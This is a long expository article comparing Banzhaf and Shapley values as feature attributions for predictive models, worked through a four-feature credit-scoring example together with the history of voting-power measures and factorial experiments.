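# Banzhaf values as feature attributions: the expected change in model output when a feature is added

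## Features as players: the background

A predictive model takes a list of inputs, its features, and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the expected price of a house. A feature attribution gives each feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to a given prediction. The Banzhaf value is one rule for computing these scores. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed it in 1965 as a measure of each voter's influence. The main alternative is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a group among its members. To apply either rule to a model, an analyst first has to recast the prediction as a game in which the features are the players.

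The usual example of feature attribution is a loan decision. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a model that decides on loan applications, where the attributions show how influential each feature was in the decision on one applicant. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the refusal, as Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) point out in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*. Financial firms often rely on large ensembles of decision trees, which are hard to interpret. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, class attribution with the explanations that an analyst typically generates once the model exists, possibly with only the ability to query it.

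Attribution scores are easy to find for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Each feature contributes its weight times its value. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) observe in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, this score is implicitly relative to a feature value of zero. If a model adds one point per thousand dollars of income, an income of $30,000 contributes 30 points compared with no income, but only 2 points compared with an average income of $28,000. Attribution is harder for tree ensembles and neural networks because their features interact. For example, savings may raise a credit score only if the applicant also has a steady income, so no single number in the model gives the contribution of savings alone. One way to handle this is to compute the model's output for many different sets of features and average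 over those sets.

### From a prediction to a game

In cooperative game theory, a game is a set of players and a function that assigns a number to every group of them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day. An owner who knew the profit for every possible group could calculate how much it rises when a given employee joins each group, and base that employee's pay on an average of those rises.

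In machine learning, features take the place of the employees, and the model's output takes the place of the profit. A coalition is a set of features that the analyst treats as present while treating the rest as absent. The value function v(S) is the model's output, or its average output, when only the features in coalition S are present. With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, from the empty set ∅ to the full set N. Four features give 16 coalitions, and twenty give more than a million.

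The analogy with employees is incomplete because a model f accepts only complete inputs. An employee can stay at home, but a credit model with an income column always needs some number in that column. Chen and colleagues title one section "Machine learning models are not coalitional games", and the analyst has to build the game. A present feature keeps its value from the input being explained, so v(N) always equals the actual prediction. Absence is harder to define, and researchers have done so in several ways. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the value function as often "the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-style attribution, since it also determines what a score means.

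### Four ways to make a feature absent

In the formulas below, x is the input being explained, "on S" means for the features in S, and "off S" means for all other features.

The simplest method takes a second, fixed input b, the baseline, and fills the gaps from it:

v(S) = f(x on S, b off S)

Evaluating each coalition takes one run of the model, and the result is exact, but the baseline b is hard to choose. Chen and colleagues take a linear model of height, weight and gender with a baseline of all zeros. The gender feature of a male subject scores 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model. Using average values as the baseline removes this dependence on coding for linear models, but no real person has the average value of a yes/no feature.

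The marginal average replaces the single baseline with the whole data distribution:

v(S) = E[f(x on S, X off S)]

Here X is a randomly drawn row of data and E denotes the average over such draws. In practice, the analyst takes a sample of rows, overwrites the features in S with the values from x, runs the model on every altered row and averages the outputs. The marginal average is therefore the average of many fixed-baseline games, one for each row. Filom and colleagues cite a recommended sample of 100 to 1,000 rows for one popular program, so evaluating a single coalition can take hundreds of model runs. Overwriting also ignores any connection between the features in S and the rest, so a row may combine a pensioner's age with a student's employment record, a combination absent from the training data.

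To keep such connections intact, the conditional average uses only rows that agree with x on the features in S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X = x on S]

The vertical bar means "given that". The two averages are equal when the features are statistically independent and generally differ otherwise. The conditional version is much harder to estimate, because the number of matching rows falls quickly as more features are present. Chen and colleagues mention a height of 5.879 feet, which very few people in any data set will share exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case, in which every value in x is unique in the data. Once any feature is present, the only matching row is x itself, so v(S) equals the full prediction for every nonempty coalition, and all features receive equal scores regardless of how the model uses them. Analysts can accept near matches or train an additional model to estimate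 the conditional averages, but both remedies require further choices.

The path-dependent average exists only for decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each on one feature, that ends in a leaf holding a number. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, used the fact that a trained tree usually carries a count of the training rows that reached each of its nodes. The calculation starts at the root and works down. At a node with r training rows, of which r₁ went left and r₂ went right, the value is

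v(S) at the node = v(S) at the branch that x takes, if S contains the node's feature

v(S) at the node = (r₁/r) · v(S) at the left branch + (r₂/r) · v(S) at the right branch, if it does not

The value at a leaf is the leaf's number, and the value at the root is v(S) for the whole tree. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate their methods with a small tree that tests first for fever and then for cough. It returns a risk of 80 for a patient with both and, up to rounding, 0 for everyone else. Its four leaves hold equal numbers of training rows. For a patient with both symptoms, the recursion gives 20 when S contains neither feature, 40 when it contains one, and 80 when it contains both.

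This method is convenient because it needs no data beyond the counts, but it is less clear what it estimates. Its inventors meant it to approximate the conditional average. Filom and colleagues show that in general it matches neither the conditional nor the marginal average, even for very large data sets, although it agrees with the marginal average when the features are independent. They also constructed two trees that compute the same function but whose path-dependent Shapley values rank the features differently. Sundararajan and Najmi had earlier found the assumptions unclear and asked Lundberg, who replied by email that the features implicitly follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

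*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight formulations of the Shapley value on credit, fraud and other risk data. Some of these draw the values of absent features uniformly from a range, and others take them from altered inputs that would have led to a different output. Banzhaf values can also use any such definition of absence, since the choice of v comes before the choice of scoring rule. For instance, *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) draws the values of absent features from the data distribution, with or without conditioning on S. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) computes both Banzhaf and Shapley values from the path-dependent average.

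### Marginal contributions and the two formulas

Once v is fixed, the model itself drops out of the picture and only the 2ⁿ numbers v(S) matter. The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

where S ∪ {i} is the coalition S with i added. (The word "marginal" has a different sense here than in "marginal average", which takes its name from the marginal distribution in statistics.) A feature has one marginal contribution for every coalition that lacks it, 2ⁿ⁻¹ in all, and these can differ widely. A scoring rule has to condense them into one number.

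Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value as a single formula, a weighted sum of marginal contributions, in which only the weight changes:

| | Banzhaf value βᵢ | Shapley value φᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | βᵢ = Σ [1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)) | φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)) |
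| Weights for n = 4, with s = 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/4 |

In both formulas, i is the feature under study, n is the number of features, S is a coalition without i, and s is the number of features in S. The symbol Σ means the sum over all such coalitions. The exclamation mark denotes a factorial, so 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and 0! = 1. With four features in total and one feature in S, the Shapley weight is 1! × 2! / 4! = 2/24 = 1/12.

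Both values are averages, because the weights add up to 1 in each case. With four features, one coalition without i has size 0, three have size 1, three have size 2 and one has size 3, so the Shapley weights add up to 1/4 + 3/12 + 3/12 + 1/4 = 1. Some authors, including Karczmarz and colleagues, first subtract v(∅) from every v(S) so that the empty coalition has value 0. This doesn't change either average, because the constant cancels in every difference.

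Shapley and Banzhaf values both give zero to a feature that never changes v and equal scores to two features that play interchangeable parts in v. Both are also linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores, so an analyst can score a large ensemble one tree at a time. Shapley values always add up to v(N) − v(∅), a property called efficiency, but Banzhaf values generally do not, as Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*.

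### A credit score with four features

A small invented credit model illustrates the difference. It has four yes/no features: A, a clean repayment record; B, a steady income; C, savings; and D, a long stay at one address. An applicant gets 5 points if she has B and at least one of C and D, or if she has A, C and D. Otherwise, she gets 3 points if she has A and 0 if she doesn't.

The applicant being explained has all four features and scores 5. The baseline is an applicant with none of them, who scores 0. With this fixed baseline, v(S) is the score of an applicant who has the features in S and no others. The table lists all 16 coalitions, and each row pairs a coalition that lacks A with the coalition formed by adding A.

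| Coalition without A | v | Same coalition with A | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | A | 3 |
| B | 0 | AB | 3 |
| C | 0 | AC | 3 |
| D | 0 | AD | 3 |
| BC | 5 | ABC | 5 |
| BD | 5 | ABD | 5 |
| CD | 0 | ACD | 5 |
| BCD | 5 | ABCD | 5 |

Subtracting across the rows gives the eight marginal contributions of A: 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 5 and 0. For the Banzhaf value, each of them has a weight of 1/8. For the Shapley value, the 3 points that A adds to the empty coalition have a weight of 1/4. The 9 points that it adds to coalitions of one and the 5 points that it adds to coalitions of two have a weight of 1/12, and its contribution to BCD is zero in any case. The same procedure for the other features yields these scores:

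| Feature | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| A, clean record | 23/12 ≈ 1.92 | 17/8 = 2.125 |
| B, steady income | 19/12 ≈ 1.58 | 19/8 = 2.375 |
| C, savings | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9/8 = 1.125 |
| D, long stay | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9/8 = 1.125 |
| Sum | 5 | 6.75 |

C and D are interchangeable in this model and tie under both rules. The Shapley values add up to the 5 points that separate the applicant from the baseline, while the Banzhaf values add up to 6.75. The clean record ranks first by Shapley value and the steady income ranks first by Banzhaf value, although both rules use the same model and the same 16 numbers. The following sections explain why the sums differ and why A and B change places.

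## What "the expected change when a feature is added" says exactly

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition of the other features the same weight. This rule comes from the study of voting, where it treats every way the other voters could divide as equally likely. Lionel Penrose published the idea in 1946, nineteen years before Banzhaf, but almost everyone then forgot it. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) reconstructs how Penrose, Banzhaf and others arrived at it independently.

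### From votes to features

Penrose was looking for a fair distribution of votes in a world assembly such as the new United Nations. He measured a voter's power by how far her chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. In his model everyone votes at random, yes or no with equal probability and independently of the rest. Let r be her chance of being on the winning side, and ψ the chance that she is decisive, meaning that the other votes leave the outcome up to her. Then

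r = ψ + (1 − ψ)/2 = 1/2 + ψ/2

A decisive voter always wins. If she isn't decisive, the others have already settled the outcome, and her random vote matches it half the time. Penrose's 1946 measure, r − 1/2, is therefore half the chance of being decisive. In 1952 he doubled it, which made it equal to ψ. For example, in a committee of three that decides by majority, a voter is decisive when the other two disagree, so ψ = 1/2 and r = 3/4.

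Banzhaf came to the subject through American constitutional law. The Supreme Court had ruled that each person's vote should count as equally as possible, and some proposed to achieve this by weighted voting, in which some legislators cast more votes than others. Banzhaf replied that the number of votes is a poor guide to power. Suppose a board has four members with 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 6 votes to pass. For each member, there are eight combinations of how the other three can vote. The member with 4 votes can decide the outcome in five of those combinations and the member with 1 vote in only one. The members with 3 and 2 votes can each decide it in three, so they have equal power.

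In 1965 Banzhaf only counted such combinations and wrote that "no assumptions are made as to the relative likelihood" of any of them. Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption he had no reason to count them all equally. By 1968 he called all combinations equally likely beforehand and measured power by the fraction in which a voter can change the result. For the board, the fractions are 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which are the voters' values of Penrose's ψ. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, call each such change of outcome a "swing".

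A vote is a simple kind of game in which v(S) is 1 if a motion passes when exactly the members of S vote yes, and 0 otherwise. Adding a member to the yes side changes v by 1 if she is decisive and by 0 otherwise, so her average marginal contribution is her chance of being decisive. If v(S) is a model's output instead, the average is still meaningful, but it is in the output's units, such as points or dollars.

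In 2021, Karczmarz and colleagues applied this interpretation to tree models, describing a Banzhaf value as "the expected change of the model prediction" when the feature is added. They consider this an advantage over the Shapley value, which is usually explained using the order in which features arrive. Their description omits how to choose the set that the feature joins. This matters because the Shapley value is also an expected change, but with the set drawn differently.

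Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, had already described the Banzhaf value as a player's expected marginal contribution to a random set. They draw the set from all the players, including the one under study. Adding that player changes nothing in the half of the sets that already contain it, so the average is half the usual value. Feature A of the credit example would score 1.0625 instead of 2.125. Halving every score doesn't affect rankings, but it matters to anyone who reads a score as a number of points.

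### The coin-flip procedure

With the choice of set included, the Banzhaf value of feature i is the long-run average of the following experiment:

1. Flip a fair coin for every feature except i. Features that come up heads are present and the rest are absent. Call the resulting coalition S.
2. Compute v(S).
3. Make i present too, leave all the other features as they are, and compute v(S ∪ {i}).
4. Record the change, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

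With n features there are n − 1 coins, and each pattern of heads and tails has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This is the weight in the Banzhaf formula, so the formula and the experiment define the same number.

For A, the clean repayment record, coin flips determine whether B (steady income), C (savings) and D (long stay) are present. In each round, adding A changes the score by 0, 3 or 5 points, and the average over the eight equally likely patterns is A's Banzhaf value of 2.125. Gaining a clean record therefore never raises an applicant's score by about 2 points, even though that is the average change. The changes vary enough that an average over 100 rounds typically differs from the exact value by about 0.18.

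"Expected" means averaged over the coin flips only. The coin for B is fair even if nine applicants in ten have a steady income. Data can enter the calculation only through v. With the marginal average, for example, each v(S) is a mean over rows of data, and the Banzhaf value averages the differences between those means over the coin flips.

Penrose had to defend coin flips as a description of voters. He granted that indifference "does not correspond closely with the facts", but argued that nobody can easily predict an elected representative's future decisions. An analyst doesn't need this defense, because she flips the coins herself and makes no claim about how often features occur together. But, as Datta and colleagues point out, random sets drawn this way are much more likely to contain about half the features. With 100 other features, about 96 percent of draws include between 40 and 60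 of them. For a model with many inputs, the Banzhaf value therefore describes almost entirely what a feature adds to half-complete inputs rather than to nearly complete ones.

### A difference between two averages

There is a second way to write the same quantity. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, a paper on fast attribution for tree ensembles, give it as

βᵢ = E[v(S) | i in S] − E[v(S) | i not in S]

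Here S is a coalition drawn by flipping a fair coin for each feature, including i. The first term is the mean output over all coalitions that contain i, and the second is the mean over all those that lack it. The two definitions agree because removing i pairs each coalition that contains it with exactly one that doesn't, so the average difference within pairs equals the difference between the two group averages.

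The eight coalitions of the credit example that contain A have the values 3, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5 and 5, with a mean of 4. The eight that lack it have the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0 and 5, with a mean of 1.875. The difference is 2.125, as before. The same 16 numbers, sorted differently, give the other scores:

| Feature | Mean output with the feature | Mean output without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
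| A, clean record | 4 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| B, steady income | 4.125 | 1.75 | 2.375 |
| C, savings | 3.5 | 2.375 | 1.125 |
| D, long stay | 3.5 | 2.375 | 1.125 |

Comparing the coalitions that contain i with those that don't is fair because the coin for i is independent of the other coins, so both groups have the same mix of other features. Randomly assigning patients to treatment makes the treated and untreated groups similar in the same way. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) start from this parallel in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. They study training examples instead of features, train models on random subsets of the data, and measure how a given example changes a model's behavior on average. A step in one of their proofs shows that, for any fixed inclusion probability p, including the fair coin's p = 1/2, the effect equals the mean outcome with the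 example minus the mean outcome without it.

The second form needs fewer evaluations of v overall, because one batch of random coalitions can be used for every feature. Its estimates are somewhat noisier, since the other features now differ between the two groups. With 200 evaluations, an analyst who runs 100 pairs for A will typically miss A's value by about 0.18. If she instead draws 200 separate coalitions, about half of them with A, she will typically miss by about 0.26, but she can use the same 200 evaluations for B, C and D.

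### Main effects in factorial experiments

Statisticians were computing such differences before Penrose wrote about votes. In a factorial experiment, a researcher tests several treatments in all their combinations instead of one at a time. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes how Frank Yates, following Ronald Fisher, analyzed the case of two treatments, A and B. A has one effect among those who don't receive B and another among those who do. Yates called the average of the two the main effect of A. His interaction measures how far the combined effect of the two treatments departs from the sum of their separate effects.

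Part of the credit example has the same layout. For an applicant with savings but no long stay at one address, a clean record adds 3 points if she has no steady income (from 0 to 3) and nothing if she has one (the score stays at 5). The main effect of a clean record in this two-by-two experiment is the average of these two changes, 1.5 points.

For K factors with two levels each, *Inference for Matched Tuples and Fully Blocked Factorial Designs* (2022) defines the main effect of a factor as the average difference in outcome between the combinations with that factor at one level and those with it at the other. If the factors are features, the levels are "present" and "absent", and the outcome is v(S), this definition gives the difference of means above. The Banzhaf value of a feature is therefore its main effect in a full factorial experiment on the model. A's 2.125 points are its main effect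 across 16 treatment combinations. Equal weights are also standard for factorial effects. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024), which uses these effects to study how uncertain inputs affect a model's output, notes that most textbooks define them without weights.

The link also lets us borrow experimenters' methods for reducing the number of runs. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), a study of the Shapley-based method SHAP, compares evaluating coalitions to running a factorial design. A traditional experiment may have only a few factors, but each run can be slow or expensive. Running a model takes little compute, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to evaluate them all. Experimenters handle this by running only a chosen fraction of the combinations, called a fractional factorial design, though they can then no longer estimate some of the higher-order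 interactions.

Banzhaf values also share a problem with main effects in experiments, which is that an average can hide large differences. In the small experiment, a clean record adds either 3 points or 0, so the average is 1.5 points, but no applicant gains that amount. A main effect summarizes the separate effects well if they are similar, but poorly if the treatments interact strongly.

### Removing one feature from the full set

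The leave-one-out score, v(N) − v(N without i), is the number of points the applicant would lose if only feature i were removed from the full set. In the credit example, the full set has the top score of 5, and so does every set of three features, so the leave-one-out score is 0 for all four features. The applicant would therefore lose no points without her clean record (A), even though A's Banzhaf value is 2.125.

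Leave-one-out uses only one of the eight marginal contributions. The Banzhaf value includes that contribution with a weight of 1/8, and with twenty other features the weight falls to less than one in a million. Both numbers are correct. A lender who has to answer "Would she have scored lower without her savings?" needs the leave-one-out score, and the correct answer is no. The Banzhaf value measures how much savings add on average across all combinations of the other features.

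Redundancy can hide influence on a much larger scale, as Lin and colleagues showed with a poisoning experiment on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images. Poisoned training data contains planted examples that teach the model to give a wrong label. Randomly removing up to half of the training data did not change the model's score for the wrong label. Each training example therefore had a leave-one-out score close to zero, although some examples must have taught the model its error. Their influence appeared only in subsets containing about 10 to 50 percent of the data.

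This result also shows a risk of choosing subsets by fair coin flips. With tens of thousands of examples, a coin-flip subset contains almost exactly half of them, which is at the very edge of the range where anything changed. Lin and colleagues therefore draw the inclusion probability p from a range of values, since nobody knows in advance at which subset size the influence will show. The problem matters less for a feature set of ordinary size, because its coin-flip coalitions vary more in relative size.

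### Changing a feature in the world

"Adding" a feature is an operation on the model's input. Sarpong and Commey call the marginal average, in which reference values replace the absent features, a "hard intervention". The intervention changes entries in the input and leaves everything else as it was, whereas real changes usually affect other things too.

An applicant with a clean record and a long stay at one address, but no steady income or savings, scores 3. If the analyst adds a steady income (B) to her row, the score rises to 5, a marginal contribution of 2 points. But if she has to move to another city for steady work, she gains B and loses her long stay at one address (D), and her score is still 3. The Banzhaf value of B includes the first comparison and ignores any effect a new job has on the rest of her application.

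A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk. If the model has learned that people with long stays repay their loans, the score for D reflects that pattern, whether or not staying put makes anyone more likely to repay. Training can also hide a feature's connection with the outcome. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025), which uses Banzhaf values under the name "prediction contributions", gives the example of two highly correlated features that are equally informative in the data. A tree ensemble may still reduce the influence of one of them or drop it. With a fixed baseline or the marginal average, a dropped feature gets a Banzhaf value of 0, however closely it is connected with the outcome.

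With the conditional average, v(S) is the mean prediction among cases that share the known feature values, so "adding" a feature means learning its value. The score measures how much learning that value shifts the expected prediction. A feature that the model never uses can have a nonzero score because it carries information about features that the model does use. This score also does not estimate what would happen if someone changed the feature.

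### The chance that the prediction changes

In the introduction to their paper, Karczmarz and colleagues give a second interpretation, that Banzhaf values correspond directly to the probability that a prediction changes when someone changes a feature. This is Penrose's decisiveness reading, and it is correct provided that the output is yes or no and adding the feature never turns a yes into a no. Every marginal contribution is then 0 or 1, so the average is the proportion of ones.

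Suppose the lender approves an application if the score is 5 and refuses it otherwise. This rule is equivalent to the four-member board's, with 4 votes for steady income, 3 for savings, 2 for a long stay and 1 for a clean record. The Banzhaf values for approval are 5/8 for B, 3/8 each for C and D, and 1/8 for A. Each value is the probability that adding the feature to a coin-flip coalition turns a refusal into an approval. The clean record ranks second for the score and last for the decision, so an analyst has to state which one she is explaining.

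For the score itself, the probability gloss fails. The Banzhaf value is now the chance of a change multiplied by the average size of the changes that occur:

| Feature | Chance that the score changes | Average change when it does | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean record | 5/8 | 3.4 | 2.125 |
| B, steady income | 5/8 | 3.8 | 2.375 |
| C, savings | 3/8 | 3 | 1.125 |
| D, long stay | 3/8 | 3 | 1.125 |

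A value of 2.125 can't be a probability, but a Banzhaf value is easier to mistake for one when the model returns a probability, because the value then lies between −1 and 1. If a feature raises the predicted probability of default by 0.05 in every coalition, its Banzhaf value is 0.05, but the chance that adding it changes the prediction is 100 percent.

The Banzhaf value also differs from the probability that adding a feature changes a yes/no answer if the feature sometimes changes it to yes and sometimes to no. Suppose a model with two features answers yes if exactly one is present. Adding the first feature changes the answer from no to yes if the second is absent, and from yes to no if it is present. The probability of a change is 1, but the Banzhaf value is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0.

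One can also measure the frequency of changes directly. Datta and colleagues' main measure counts how often a change in one feature alters a yes/no classification, and takes absolute values so that changes in opposite directions can't cancel. They applied it to Google's display advertising, where a Spanish-language ad produced the strongest influence of any feature. For features with two states and a complete set of cases, their count agrees with the Banzhaf count if all the changes go in the same direction.

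Three properties seem reasonable for a measure of influence: it gives zero to a feature that never matters, it doesn't depend on how the features and their states are named, and its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the separate scores. Datta and colleagues proved that the only measure with all three gives zero to every feature. The Banzhaf value lacks the second property because it treats "present" and "absent" differently. Taking absolute values makes the measure treat the two states alike, but it then loses the third property.

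### When positive and negative changes cancel

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, a survey of attribution rules from game theory, construct a game in which cancellation wipes out every score. It has three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The value is 0 for the empty set and for the full set, and 1 for every coalition in between. A fraud filter would behave in this way if it flagged applications with one or two of three documents attached, but passed those with none or all. The changes that x₁ makes are as follows:

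| Coalition without x₁ | v | v with x₁ added | Change | Banzhaf weight | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| x₂, x₃ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The Banzhaf value is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The three features are interchangeable, so they all score 0, although the output depends on them. The Shapley weights also give 0, since 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, even though Naudot and colleagues attribute the result to the Banzhaf value's equal weighting of coalitions. The Shapley values have to be 0 here because they are equal and, by efficiency, add up to v(N) − v(∅) = 0. For the Shapley value, the survey uses a different game, in which only the coalitions {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} have the value 1, and all the scores are again 0 under both rules.

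Each rule can also fail where the other succeeds. If v is 1 for coalitions of exactly two of the three features and 0 otherwise, every Shapley value is 0 and every Banzhaf value is 1/4. If v is 1 for coalitions with an odd number of features and 0 otherwise, every Banzhaf value is 0 and every Shapley value is 1/3. The zeros occur because changes of opposite sign cancel when averaged, and any fixed set of weights fails for some games. Leave-one-out happens to do better in the fraud filter example, where removing any one document changes the output from 0 to 1 and gives each feature a score of −1. In the credit example, it was the only one of the three rules that gave every feature a score of 0.

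Naudot and colleagues also prove that total cancellation is impossible if v never falls as features join and isn't zero everywhere. At least one feature then has a nonzero Banzhaf value, and the same holds for the Shapley value. The credit example meets this condition. If a single feature's changes never differ in sign, they can't cancel, whatever the other features do, so a score of 0 means that the feature makes no difference to any coalition.

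Few large models have such a guarantee, and partial cancellation is harder to notice than a complete set of zeros. A feature that adds 4 points in half of the coalitions and subtracts 3 in the other half has a Banzhaf value of 0.5, the same as a feature that always adds half a point. An analyst who works with pairs can distinguish the two by checking the signs of the changes recorded in step 4 of the coin-flip procedure before she averages them.

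## Shapley values and the order in which features are added

The Shapley value is usually explained by adding features one at a time, in random order, until all of them are present. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders. Karczmarz and colleagues object that the features of an input have no order.

### Credit at the moment of joining

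Suppose we add the features of the credit example in the order savings (C), clean record (A), long stay (D), steady income (B). Savings alone leave the score at 0. The clean record then raises it to 3, the long stay raises it to 5, and the steady income leaves it unchanged. In this order A gets 3 points, D gets 2, and B and C get none. These points add up to 5, as they do in every order, because each change starts where the previous one ended.

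Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, define the value as the average of these credits over all n! orders, with every order equally likely. Four features have 24 orders, which the following table groups by what is present when A joins:

| Place of A in the order | Features already present | Number of orders | Change when A joins | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
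| First | None | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Second | B, C or D | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Third | B and C, or B and D | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | C and D | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Last | B, C and D | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The credits total 46 points, so A's Shapley value is 46/24 = 23/12, or about 1.92.

Going through every order soon becomes impractical. Ten features can be added in 3,628,800 orders, but only 512 coalitions lack a given feature. Kurz and Napel therefore recommend doing the computation by summing over coalitions. This works because A's credit depends on which features are present when it joins, not on the order in which they arrived.

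To find the weight of a coalition S, we count the orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The s features in S can arrive in s! different orders. Feature i comes next, and the remaining n − s − 1 features can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders. The share of all orders is therefore

s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

which is the Shapley weight from the first section. For A and the coalition of C and D, the matching orders are C, D, A, B and D, C, A, B. They make up 2 of the 24 orders, so the weight is 1/12.

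The empty coalition has three times the weight of each one-feature coalition. A comes first in a quarter of all orders, and in those orders it always joins the empty coalition. It also comes second in a quarter of all orders, but those are split equally among three one-feature coalitions.

### The objection that features have no order

The argument of Karczmarz and colleagues has three premises:

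1. The Shapley weights count orderings, both of the features that are present and of those that are absent.
2. The features of an input have no order. A row that reads (man, 40) describes the same person as one that reads (40, man).
3. A score built on orderings of things that have no order lacks a natural meaning.

They conclude that the Shapley value satisfies efficiency only through an unintuitive definition. In 1965, Banzhaf had similarly criticized Shapley's measure of voting power for attaching importance to the order in which legislators appear in a coalition. Several later authors repeated this criticism, but in their history of the subject, Felsenthal and Machover call it a misunderstanding.

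The second premise is true of an ordinary data table, and the Shapley value is consistent with it. Because the value averages over all orders, swapping two columns of the table only swaps their scores. In the example of (man, 40), the Shapley and Banzhaf values of "man" are equal, because with only two features, each feature has two marginal contributions and both rules give each of them a weight of 1/2.

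Karczmarz and colleagues also cite advice from the economist Annick Laruelle, who suggests using the Shapley index when the order of the players matters and the Banzhaf index when it doesn't. This advice is hard to apply to a model. If the order of the features affected the output, (man, 40) and (40, man) would need two values. Both formulas require v to assign a single number to each set of features, so neither could be used.

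That leaves the first and third premises. Counting orders is one way to derive the Shapley weights, but the objection fails unless counting orders is the only way to give them a meaning.

### Drawing the coalition without an order

The following procedure produces the Shapley value of feature i and never puts the features in order:

1. Draw a size s from 0 to n − 1, with every size equally likely.
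2. Draw a coalition of s other features, with every coalition of that size equally likely.
3. Record the change in v when feature i joins that coalition.

Each size has probability 1/n, and there are (n − 1)! / [s! (n − s − 1)!] coalitions of size s. Dividing 1/n by this number gives s! (n − s − 1)! / n!, the same weight as before. Karczmarz and colleagues write the Shapley formula in this form, as 1/n times the reciprocal of the number of coalitions of each size, so their formula contains no orderings.

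For A, the procedure and the coin flips compare as follows:

| Size of the coalition A joins | Number of coalitions | Average change | Probability, Shapley | Probability, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 3 | 5/3 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Averaging the changes with the first set of probabilities gives 23/12, and with the second 17/8. Ruff and Pukelsheim (2010) make the same comparison for votes in *A probabilistic synopsis of binary decision rules*. Both sets of probabilities make all coalitions of the same size equally likely, so the two values differ only because of how often each size occurs.

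In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) applied the Shapley value to committees and explained it by lining up the members in every possible order. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, quote their warning that this scheme "is just a convenient conceptual device". Felsenthal and Machover go further and regard the random order as a mere representation that nobody should take seriously as an account of how coalitions form. In their view, only the appeal of its axioms can justify the Shapley index, whereas the Banzhaf measure follows directly from a probability model of voting.

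Shapley and Shubik argued from axioms that any way of dividing power other than theirs would violate either symmetry, which requires equal power for members in equal positions, or additivity, which concerns committees made up of independent parts. Felsenthal and Machover point out that this claim was false for voting. Shapley's 1953 proof covers the class of all cooperative games and requires adding games together, but the sum of two voting games is usually not a voting game. This gap does not affect feature attribution, because a model's output can take any numerical value. In that setting, as Kurz and Napel restate the theorem, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry and gives a score of zero to features that never change v.

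The objection that a random order is unrealistic matters less for features than for voters, because features don't negotiate or form alliances, and the analyst chooses the coalitions under either rule. She can draw a coalition's size at random as easily as she can flip a coin for each feature. The Shapley value is then an expected change in model output when a feature is added, just as the Banzhaf value is. But this procedure doesn't justify making all sizes equally likely.

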